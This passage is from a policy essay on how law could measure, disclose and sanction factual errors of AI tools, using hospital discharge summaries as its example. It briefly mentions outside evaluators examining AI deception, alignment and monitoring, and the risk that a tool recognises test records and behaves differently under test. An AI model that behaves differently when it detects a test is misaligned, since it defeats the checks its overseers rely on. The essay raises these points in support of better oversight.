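Defenders of the comparison can reply that doctors' errors are not independent either, since doctors learn from the same textbooks and guidelines. A provider can also correct a repeated error everywhere with one update, which is much faster than retraining 1,000 doctors. But the provider can correct an error only if someone notices it, so a rule that relies on such updates should require the provider to look for repeated errors after launch.

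A doctor is also a weaker check on a tool when both tend to err on the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals record for each case whether the clinician, the model or both were wrong. In its invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician errs in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. The model has the lower error rate, 7.5% against the clinician's 9.5%. If their errors were independent, both would err in only about seven cases, so each is a weaker check on the other than the error rates alone suggest.

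Amoei and colleagues would reject a tool if such shared errors exceeded 1.2 times the number expected by chance. It is hard to prove that a tool stays within this limit. At these error rates, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A single hospital could hardly run an audit of 20,000 cases.

### Errors that are harder to notice

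A tool with a lower error rate than doctors could still injure more patients if doctors overlook its errors more often. Suppose doctors catch 60% of the major errors in colleagues' summaries but only 40% of those in the tool's. With major errors in 4% of doctors' summaries and 3% of the tool's, uncaught errors would remain in 1.6% of the doctors' summaries and 1.8% of the tool's.

There are reasons to expect a gap like this. When people are tired, their writing shows it. The headache specialists found bad grammar and a missing word ("inhalation of 100%", without "oxygen"), which give a reader reason to be careful with the rest. By contrast, Amoei and colleagues point out that a model's invented reference reads much like a real one.

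Two experiments confirm that professionals miss errors in advice they believe comes from an AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who received ChatGPT's unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI. Even very experienced readers were right only 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was correct.

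Neither experiment tested wrong advice from a colleague, so it is uncertain whether machine errors are harder to catch than human ones. A regulator could find out by giving reviewing doctors a mix of human and machine summaries, without saying which is which, and comparing how many errors from each source they miss. The errors that remain after review are closer to what patients experience than either source's raw error rate.

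### What a baseline costs, and how it moves

Expert comparisons are expensive, and *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (2025) notes that qualified experts also disagree with one another. If doctors spend half an hour writing each of 500 summaries, and two graders each spend ten minutes on every one of those and the system's 500, the test takes about 580 hours. Hospitals can avoid the writing by using archived summaries, as the Californian and Dutch researchers did. A regulator could also pay for one human baseline and let every provider use it.

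For many questions there is no human baseline and no obvious way to get one, because no profession answers everything that people ask a general chatbot. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models on chemistry and biology, developers who compare a model with people should report how many took part and how their conditions differed from the model's. Developers who make no comparison should explain why and offer another way to interpret the score. A law could borrow both requirements, but an explanation would not replace a limit on errors.

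The baseline will also change as professionals use AI themselves. According to a figure cited by Wu and colleagues, 66% of American physicians already use language models. Not using AI may even become negligent. The Law Gazette reports that, according to the Taskforce's statement, a lawyer could be liable for failing to use AI "when a professional exercising reasonable care and skill would have done so". If doctors with AI make major errors in 2% of summaries, a new tool that makes them in 3% is better than doctors were without AI but worse than doctors who use it.

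Regulators could keep the old standard by barring the human experts in the test from using AI, as Vals AI did. But doctors who normally work with AI may lose some of their skill without it, and the standard would then fall. Letting the experts use AI makes the test reflect real practice, but it could also let the standard fall over time. Suppose a tool passes if its error rate is no more than two percentage points above the doctors' rate. A tool at 6% would pass against doctors at 4%. If doctors then relied on it so heavily that they also reached 6%, the next tool could pass at 8%. The simplest protection is to keep a fixed set of records with the summaries that doctors wrote before they had AI, and to cap the permitted error rate at the doctors' original rate plus the margin.

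### The best available AI as the comparator

The comparator could be the best AI system on the market instead of human experts. Evans and colleagues' negligent-falsehood standard uses other AI systems in a similar way. Running another system on 500 records takes minutes, although people still have to grade the results. A standard based on the best system also becomes stricter as the technology improves.

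The choice of comparator can decide nearly everything. In the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, direct use of AI recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases with the best system and 24.6% with the worst. Doing nothing could have caused it in 37%. Every system would therefore pass a rule of "better than no advice", and one that required systems to be within 2 points of the best would exclude any that exceeded 4.9%. (More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so these rates say little about false statements.)

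However, a best-AI rule sets no minimum standard. If every system on the market is bad at some task, the best of them still passes. The rule also misses errors that models share, which Kim and colleagues found to be common among the most accurate ones. If all of them misread the same laboratory format, none does worse than the others, but a comparison with doctors who read it correctly would expose the error. Using the best model as the grader would make this worse. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates less accurate models because it marks an answer right when it makes the same mistake itself.

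A provider's lawful tool could also become unlawful overnight because another company released a better one, perhaps at 50 times the price. A legislature could reduce this problem by comparing the tool with the best system of similar cost from a year earlier.

The best-AI rule could also apply on top of the human one. The hospital tool makes major errors in 3% of summaries, compared with 4% for doctors. But if a similarly priced rival had made major errors in only 0.5% of summaries over the past year, the tool would be 2.5 points worse than the best available system. It would then fail a rule that allowed a 2-point margin, even though patients who relied on it were safer than with doctors alone.

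## Duties to disclose error

A duty of disclosure requires providers to tell users about their AI systems' errors, but it lets them sell a system with any error rate. Users need error rates to compare systems, and usually only the providers have them. The argument for this approach is that a hospital and a novelist need different levels of accuracy, and each knows its own needs better than a legislature does. How much users learn depends on which of four things the provider has to disclose.

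| Duty | What the user learns | What a regulator can check |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | Errors happen | Whether the notice is there and easy to see |
| Published error rate | How often errors happen on average | Whether a repeat of the test gives a similar rate |
| Signal or source with each answer | Which answers to check, or where to check them | Whether the signals match accuracy and the sources support the answers |
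| Explanation of an advertised figure | What the figure measures | Whether the provider's records support it |

### Warnings that outputs may be wrong

New York's legislature passed a bill on 9 March 2026 that would have required an accuracy warning on every generative AI system (Troutman Pepper Locke, *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill*, 2026). The vote was nearly unanimous. Two state lawmakers had introduced the bill after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against them and several colleagues in 2024. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November (Campbell, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026).

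The final text of the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would have required the owner, licensee or operator of a system to "clearly and conspicuously display a notice" that the system's outputs may be inaccurate. The penalty for omitting the notice would have been up to $1,000 per user. A provider that failed to show it to a million New Yorkers could therefore have owed $1 billion, whether its chatbot was wrong in 30% of its answers or 0.1%, while a provider that showed it would have owed nothing at either error rate.

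Business groups opposed the bill on several grounds. The Business Council of New York State objected in its memo, *S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)*, that the bill covered internal tools and imposed penalties even where nobody had been harmed. If 200 doctors had used the hospital tool without a notice, the penalty could have reached $200,000 even if every summary was right.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) asked how a voice-only system could "display" anything. It also warned that people stop noticing warnings they encounter too often (alert fatigue), as happens with cookie notices and hospital alarms. Some of its other complaints were about words that are not in the final text, such as "inappropriate". But it was right that the bill did not clearly define a violation. The final text counts each user as a separate violation "for each instance", so a person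 who opened a chatbot ten times without seeing a notice might count as one violation or ten.

Hochul objected mainly that the bill treated all systems alike, including those that produce art or fiction, and might therefore violate constitutional protections of free speech. Netflix, the Motion Picture Association, and trade groups that represent OpenAI and Meta had lobbied her on the bill. The bill's Assembly sponsor, Clyde Vanel, hopes to negotiate a compromise next year. The law would have changed very little for some large providers. Campbell notes that ChatGPT already displays such a warning, while Grok, the chatbot on X, has one in its terms but not on the screen where users type.

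Italy got three AI providers to warn users about hallucinations without passing a new law. The Italian Competition Authority, which also enforces consumer law, investigated DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI over the risk of hallucinations. It suspected an unfair commercial practice, according to Reuters' *Italy closes antitrust probes into AI firms after commitments on ‘hallucination’ risks* (2026). On 30 April 2026 the authority announced that it had closed all three cases in exchange for binding commitments. It imposed no fines and made no finding of infringement, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026).

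DeepSeek's commitments include a permanent banner in Italian below the box where users type, telling them to "always verify the accuracy of the responses". An official can check this in a minute with a web browser. GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* reports that the company had 90 days to carry out its commitments. The authority also wanted users to see the information before they register or pay, when they can still choose another product.

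Since 2025, California clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health have had to say so and explain how to reach a human. The duty doesn't apply if a licensed professional has reviewed the message. Clinics don't have to tell patients how accurate the message is likely to be.

A general warning has the same weakness, because it appears beside every answer and so can't help a reader tell which ones are wrong. It also reads the same on a good system as on a bad one. And it leaves the checking to the user, which the Munich court did not accept as a defence for Google's false overview.

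### Whether readers act on warnings and sources

There is little evidence that standard warnings make people more careful with AI. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers in finance and medicine, treats their effectiveness as uncertain and describes two ways they could fail. Users may stop noticing the warnings, as CCIA also argued, or they may take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

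Even a warning that people heed may catch few errors. Suppose a banner persuaded doctors to check an extra 10% of the hospital tool's 20,000 claims, chosen at random. They would check 2,000 more claims and find about ten of the 100 false ones. To be useful, a disclosure has to change how people treat wrong answers more than how they treat right ones.

Source links seem to help people judge when to rely on an AI's answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 people that separated the effects of explanations and sources. Explanations, meaning details that support the answer, made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones.

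In a hypothetical set of 20,000 claims, 100 are false. If explanations raised doctors' reliance on all claims by five percentage points, doctors would act on 995 more true claims and five more false ones. If sources raised reliance on true claims by three points and cut reliance on false ones by ten, doctors would act on 597 more true claims and ten fewer false ones. A law requiring providers to "explain" their answers could therefore do harm if they responded with more persuasive prose, so requiring sources is safer.

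A doctor on a ward may have less time to follow links than people in an experiment do, and links alone don't show her which claims to check first. She can start with the claims the hospital tool marks "probably", since they include 80 of its 100 false claims. The two kinds of disclosure therefore work best together, because the links make each of those checks quick.

A regulator can use software to test whether every link opens, but only a grader can tell whether the page supports the claim. In the Munich case, the first page that Google cited didn't mention the publisher at all. The grader could limit the work by checking a random sample. A rule that required only a link could make things worse, since readers may trust a claim more because it has a source, even if they never open it.

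### What a published error rate is good for

A hospital can use an error rate to decide whether to buy a tool and how closely to check it. In the earlier example, paying a nurse €15,000 to check 1,000 summaries was worthwhile because she caught half of the severe errors, which prevented €25,000 of harm.

Suppose the provider had told the hospital that severe errors occur in one summary per 100,000. The hospital would expect 0.01 severe errors in 1,000 summaries and value the nurse's work at €50. It would sensibly do without her, losing €25,000 to save €15,000. A false error rate can do more damage than a missing one, because a hospital with no figure might have kept the nurse to be safe.

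The disclosed rate also has to be the right one, because the hospital tool's provider could truthfully publish anything from 0.025% to 8%, depending on what it counts. Once the accuracy duty in the EU's AI Act applies, providers of high-risk systems will have to declare the systems' accuracy, but they will propose the metric themselves. Two hospital tools could therefore comply with figures that nobody can compare.

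A better rule would specify the metric for each type of product and require the provider to publish the raw counts along with the percentage. A buyer of the hospital tool who is told that "5 of 1,000 summaries had a severe error" can work out that the true rate could be as high as 1.05%. The provider should also have to break the figure down by the conditions that affect it most. An average of 0.5% would mislead a geriatric ward where most records are long, because the rate for long records is 3.2%.

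A regulator can check a published error rate by repeating the test, but this costs as much as enforcing a maximum rate. In most enforcement so far, authorities have instead asked companies to justify numbers they chose to advertise, which is cheaper.

### Pieces Technologies and the rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, the Texas company mentioned earlier, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records. Its advertising put the "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and the "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. The two limits are equal, and a buyer can't tell from the labels alone how "critical" differs from "severe". The company had by then generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the rate was per summary, fewer than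 about 54 summaries would have contained a severe hallucination.

The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated under the state's law against deceptive trade practices and announced a settlement in September 2024. His office alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and could have misled hospitals about how accurate and safe the products were.

Pieces denied wrongdoing. In a statement that Alder published in *The HIPAA Journal*, it said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the settlement. According to the company, the settlement did not mention the safety of its products and dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates under a severity scale. The company also said that there was no evidence the public had ever been at risk, and that the industry had no common scale for hallucinations in hospital summaries. No court ruled on these claims, so the real hallucination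 rate remains unknown.

The company's objection that there is no common scale for severity has merit. Of the hospital tool's 100 false claims, five are severe under a strict definition and 44 under a broader one. But the lack of a common scale is also the best argument for what Texas required, because without one, a hospital can't interpret the rate of severe errors until the company supplies its own definition.

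The settlement runs for five years. Whenever Pieces advertises a metric for its generative AI, it must clearly disclose how it defines the metric and calculated the result. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor to measure the product's performance and keep its advertising in line with the auditor's findings. It must also avoid misleading claims about accuracy and tell customers about known risks and limitations. Pieces paid no fine, although Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) notes that the law allowed up to $10,000 per violation.

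The duty to disclose the method is probably the most valuable part. To show a severe error rate of one in 100,000, a company needs about 300,000 graded summaries without a single severe error. Pieces had written 18 times that many, so it had enough to grade. A hospital would want to know how many of them anyone had checked, and whether the checker was a doctor or another program. With that information, it could reject an implausible rate without waiting for an attorney general.

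The auditor option is less open. A hospital would have to trust the auditor, but it wouldn't need a statistician to interpret the company's account of its own test. That may be a good tradeoff for a small clinic.

### The Workado order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, brought a similar case in 2025 against Workado, an Arizona company that sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. The tool classifies text and doesn't generate answers, but the same law applies to accuracy claims about chatbots.

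Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and other systems, and charged $49 a month for unlimited use. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company had not built the underlying model or tested it for the advertised uses. Students in Norway developed the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% came from their tests on academic text. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain prose.

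The students had also tested the model on non-academic text and published the results. On a mix of human and AI writing, its best accuracy was 74.5%. It correctly identified only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it reported that independent testing had shown an accuracy of just 53% on general content, and an official compared the product to a coin toss. That was loosely put. The tests were independent of Workado but not of the model's developers, and the 53% covers AI-written texts only. If it came from the same test as the 74.5%, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the tool must have recognised about 96% of the human ones:

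$$\frac{53.2\% + 95.8\%}{2} = 74.5\%$$

Random guessing would have recognised half. The tool was still far worse than advertised, but the difference between 96% and 50% matters a great deal to a student who fears a false accusation of cheating. A press release about the tool's misleading accuracy figure included another figure that needed explaining.

The FTC approved the final order 3–0, and it took effect in August 2025. Workado neither admitted nor denied the main allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars the company from making any claim about how well its detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim. This means tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The order lasts 20 years and requires no payment, but each later violation could cost up to $53,088.

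Workado must also keep detailed records of its tests, including:

- the protocol and the reasons for choosing the metrics
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test
- the reasons why the test data suit the uses that the company expects
- any evidence that contradicts the claim, such as customer complaints.

The third item addresses what went wrong at Workado and would also help with medical software. If the hospital tool's provider had tested mainly on short records, it would have to explain why the result supports a claim about geriatric wards. The fourth item stops a company from running ten tests, advertising the best result and deleting the others.

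Customers see none of these records. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a duty to post a statement of the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such duty, although its definitions still refer to one by name. Two advocacy groups asked for independent testing, and one also wanted Workado to publish the tool's efficacy on its website. The FTC declined because it considered the ban on unsupported claims sufficient. Texas therefore did more for buyers by requiring Pieces to show them its definition and method, while the FTC did more for investigators.

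*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa, Arizona, Montana and five other states have since sued OpenAI, alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice. These suits involve more than a single advertised percentage, so they may be much harder to prove than the case against Workado.

### When silence is safer

Pieces and Workado could each comply by deleting its accuracy figure. Workado had done so by the time it settled. The email the FTC made it send to customers says Workado has stopped making the 98% claim and won't make accuracy claims "unless we can prove them". Customers now know the old figure lacked support, but the order doesn't require Workado to give them a better one.

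A rule that applies only to advertised figures can favour the worse product. Suppose the hospital tool's provider advertises that 0.5% of its summaries contain severe errors, while a rival advertises "summaries you can trust" although 3% of its summaries contain them. Investigators can test the first provider's figure, but consumer law often treats a vague boast like the rival's as too general to be misleading.

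Honest testing carries a legal risk as well. If the tool's true rate is exactly 0.5%, a second test of 1,000 summaries will find eight or more severe errors about 13% of the time by chance alone. A cautious lawyer might advise the provider to publish nothing. A legislature could reduce this risk by protecting a provider that publishes its raw counts, method and confidence bound, as long as it updates them with new results. A published bound of "at most 1.05%, with 95% confidence" would still fairly describe the first test even if the second came out worse.

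Economists have a well-known argument that providers would be expected to disclose their error rates voluntarily. Suppose three tools make severe errors in 0.5%, 2% and 6% of summaries, and no provider publishes its rate. Hospitals assume the average, about 2.8%, so the best provider gains by publishing. Hospitals then expect 4% from the other two, so the second provider also publishes, and hospitals can infer that the remaining tool has the highest rate.

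This works only if buyers notice when a provider publishes no figures, testing is cheap, and the figures are comparable. The vendor of legal research tools that kept its Vals AI results private presumably expected that withholding them would hurt it less than a bad score. The surest remedy is to require every provider of the same type of product to publish the same metric, whether or not it advertises. That is feasible for discharge summaries, but for a general chatbot someone would first have to choose which of its many uses to measure.

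Mandatory publication still wouldn't require providers to be accurate. A provider could report severe errors in 20% of its summaries, attach a warning and a source to each summary, and satisfy all four duties. Publishing the rate might also help the provider in court, because product liability depends on the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the provider could argue that no doctor expected a lower rate.

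Disclosure might lead buyers to refuse an error-prone tool, but a hospital has less reason to refuse one because its patients suffer the errors. If the tool saves the hospital €20 of a doctor's time per summary and most of the cost of injuries falls on patients, the hospital may knowingly accept more errors than its patients would. Disclosure works better for someone who chooses a chatbot for her own tax questions, since she can weigh the error rate against the price and bears the result herself.

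## Who measures compliance, and what follows a failed test

Whether a law caps the error rate or only requires providers to publish it, someone has to check the system's claims against the facts. This could be the provider, an auditor it pays, an independently funded evaluator, a public body, or users who notice errors. For medical summaries, these options compare roughly as follows.

| Measurer | Access | Expertise | Independence | Cost |
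|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Everything, including logs of real use | Knows the system best | None | Low, since it tests anyway |
| Paid auditor | Whatever the contract grants | Strong on procedure, may have to hire clinicians | Weak if the provider can switch auditors | A fee from the provider |
| Independent evaluator | Whatever the provider permits | High in a few fields | Better, but the provider can end the access | Grants and donations |
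| Public body | Whatever the law lets it demand | Often has to hire it | Strong towards the provider | Taxes or a levy |
| Users | Only the answers they receive | Doctors know their own patients | Strong | Almost nothing |

User reports cost little to collect but are hard to turn into an error rate. Doctors notice three of the hospital tool's five severe errors per 1,000 summaries. If they report only one, the tool's severe error rate seems to be 0.1% rather than 0.5%. A hospital that persuaded its doctors to report all three would seem to have a tool three times as bad. Reports are more useful for finding errors that a random sample misses, such as the one laboratory format that the tool always misreads.

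Auditors have a reason to please the clients who choose and pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers chose the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

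Anthropic has a similar problem with one of its evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place staff inside Anthropic, but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A law could copy the Gujarat experiment without requiring a large staff of graders. A public body would collect a levy from providers, pick the auditor for each product and regrade part of every sample.

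### What outside evaluators may see and publish

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices, with access to internal tools similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls into them.

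Redaction can remove much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to the study, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers that they rested on redacted material.

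That day METR also published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. An embedded evaluator can publicly disagree with its host, although readers may have to take some of its reasons on trust.

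OpenAI's programme is more limited. OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November): METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out some of their terms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms.

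| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What the company may redact | Predefined categories of sensitive information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto | Information from employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results about internal-only models |

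Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI had to approve its staff and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI declined. Its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but it could be dangerous when a tool misstates drug doses, because doctors need to know about the error at once.

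Critics consider both programmes too weak. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access is narrow and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

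Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force it to step aside. A public body could apply those rules to its graders, but it might then struggle to find enough eligible graders in a small field.

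Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI set up its programme to audit factual accuracy. METR's work at Anthropic concerns severe risks, and OpenAI's assessors examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Transluce will look at how well OpenAI tests for deception, which is a different problem from an unintended error, such as a wrong drug dose.

For an accuracy audit, graders need the version of the system that hospitals use, the patients' records, and a complete list of summaries from which to draw their own sample. They don't have to read source code or interview engineers to find out whether a summary matches a record. An error count also reveals few technical secrets, so a law could permit redaction of patients' details and little else.

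Measuring compliance would take about as much work as METR's November study. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. That is roughly 1,100 hours, in which clinicians could check about 6,600 hospital summaries at ten minutes each.

### Certification before release and adjudication afterwards

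Evans and colleagues propose two kinds of institution. A certification body would test a system before release and certify it only if it met the standard. An adjudication body would act later, when someone challenged a statement, and could judge either that statement or the whole system. Industry could set up these bodies itself, or a law could create them.

The hospital tool would need both certifiers and adjudicators. Certifiers would estimate how often it makes errors and look for the worst ones it can make. They would probably never see a case like Mrs Smith's misfiled allergy note. Her doctor could bring the tool's summary to the adjudicators, who would ask whether the tool should have spotted the misfiling and whether it was making the same mistake for other patients.

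Evaluators will also make mistakes, so Evans and colleagues want providers to be able to present evidence for a challenged statement. They also want evaluators to publish detailed reasons in at least some cases, mark many judgements as provisional and keep re-examining them. They take ideas from courts, which hear both sides and allow appeals, from Wikipedia, which incorporates new information quickly, and from prediction markets, which pay people for being right. These ideas are hard to combine. For example, marking a ruling as provisional does little to help a provider that has already withdrawn a product because of it.

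Evaluators should also understand each subject at least as well as the system they judge. Otherwise they have to either penalise claims they can't verify or assume those claims are right. Clinicians with the patient's record can meet this condition for a discharge summary, but it will be harder for evaluators of systems that answer questions at the edge of scientific research.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

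A grader's raw count can be far from the true error rate even if the grader is good. Let $p$ be the true share of false claims, $s$ the share of false claims that the grader catches and $f$ the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. The share of all claims it flags is

$$q = sp + f(1-p)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose a grader catches 90% of false claims, wrongly flags 3% of true ones and flags 6% of claims in all. The actual share of false claims is then (0.06 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or about 3.4%. Without this correction, a provider with a limit of 5% would fail a test it should have passed. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

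The correction is unreliable when errors are rare. The hospital tool makes 100 false claims and 19,900 true ones. This grader would flag 90 of the false claims and 597 of the true ones, for a total of 687, nearly seven times the real number of errors. The formula gives the true error rate of 0.5% only if the examiner knows $f$ precisely. With an estimate of 2.5% for $f$, the examiner would calculate an error rate of 1.1%, and with 3.5%, a negative one. To measure $f$ to within a tenth of a percentage point, the examiner would need to run the grader on more than 100,000 claims already known to be true.

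Clinicians could check every flagged claim in 23 hours, at two minutes per flag, compared with 167 hours to read all 1,000 summaries. They would reject the 597 false alarms and confirm 90 errors, and dividing 90 by 0.9 gives the correct total of 100. The estimate then depends only on $s$, the share of errors the grader catches, which the examiner can measure by planting false claims in summaries. If the grader caught 90 of 100 planted errors, the true value of $s$ would probably lie between 84% and 96%, which puts the tool's total between 94 and 107 errors. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the tool's own, however, the examiner will underestimate the error rate.

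### How far model graders agree with experts

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) tested a grader on almost the same task, using a language model to check statements from discharge summaries against patients' records. The grader matched the clinicians' combined verdict up to 92.7% of the time, while individual clinicians agreed with each other at most 88.5% of the time.

But agreement is a poor guide when errors are rare. A program that marked every claim true would agree with a perfect grader on 99.5% of the hospital tool's claims and catch none of its errors. A regulator should therefore ask for $s$ and $f$ separately, measured on the kind of document the graded product writes.

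When model and human graders disagree, the model is sometimes right. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Yang and colleagues had a model check about 16,000 claims using Google searches. It agreed with paid crowd workers on 72% of them. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with the model in 76. Crowd workers aren't experts, so this doesn't show that a model would grade more accurately than a clinician.

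Model graders can also reject right answers because of their format, as in Sánchez's test, and accept errors they would make themselves. Choosing a grader from a different developer would only partly solve the second problem.

### Journalists as graders

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, has shown that experts can grade a large test themselves. In its BBC-led study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave the answers in 14 languages.

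The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as outdated or invented details. Some answers still named Francis as pope weeks after his death. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing. The 20% figure is more relevant to a duty of truthfulness, because an answer can be true and still cite a bad source.

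The study is a useful model for a regulator because the broadcasters asked every assistant a common set of questions and graded the answers by shared criteria. But broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, so they have an interest in the result. They also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' journalism where possible, a request most people don't make. And they tested free versions from the spring of 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

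Repeating such a test can show whether products are improving. In a smaller round that the BBC ran several months earlier, 51% of the answers had significant problems. In the BBC's part of the larger study, 37% did.

### How American laboratories prove their accuracy

Federal rules based on a 1988 law require US medical laboratories that do more than the simplest tests to pass regular checks of their accuracy, known as proficiency testing. Each laboratory must enrol with an approved outside body. For most substances, that body sends five samples three times a year, and the laboratory must report what they contain. It must handle them like patients' samples, with its usual staff and methods, and without comparing results with other laboratories.

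The pass mark for most tests is 80%, or four samples out of five. For blood groups and for checks that donated blood is compatible with a patient, it is 100%, because one mistake can kill. For many tests, the answer counted as correct is the one that at least 80% of ten or more reference laboratories, or of all participants, gave.

A laboratory that fails one round must correct the problem. If it fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, regulators can order training or technical help, or stop it from performing that test. To resume after a suspension, it must pass two rounds in a row and generally wait at least six months. A laboratory that deliberately sends its samples to another laboratory for analysis can lose its certificate for a year or more.

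Testing five samples per round can detect only gross faults. A laboratory that gets 5% of samples wrong has about a 0.2% chance of failing two out of three rounds. If it gets 20% wrong, the chance is only 17%, and if it gets half wrong, the chance is 91%.

A regulator of medical summaries could test more thoroughly, because software can process 3,000 records as easily as five. The outside body would write invented patient records, each with a list of facts that a summary must include, and mix them into the tool's normal work. Graders could then count omissions as well as false claims. The rule could demand a perfect score for allergies, as with blood groups, and accept a lower one for appointment dates. However, invented records are probably tidier than real ones, and the test works only if the tool can't recognise them and behave differently.

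### From correction to withdrawal

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. A law can give the findings more influence by setting the consequences of a failed test in advance. For the hospital tool, the law could set five sanctions of increasing severity.

1. **Correction.** The provider fixes each severe error that comes to light, looks for others like it and tells the hospitals affected. This applies even if the tool has passed its test.
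2. **Retest.** A tool that exceeds the limit gets a short period for repairs and then a new test on fresh records.
3. **Restricted use.** If the tool fails again, the regulator bars it from the records that it handles badly. The hospital tool, which does much worse on long records, could stay in use for short ones.
4. **Fines.** These apply if the provider ignores a restriction, conceals results or keeps exceeding the limit.
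5. **Withdrawal.** The regulator takes the tool off the market until it passes.

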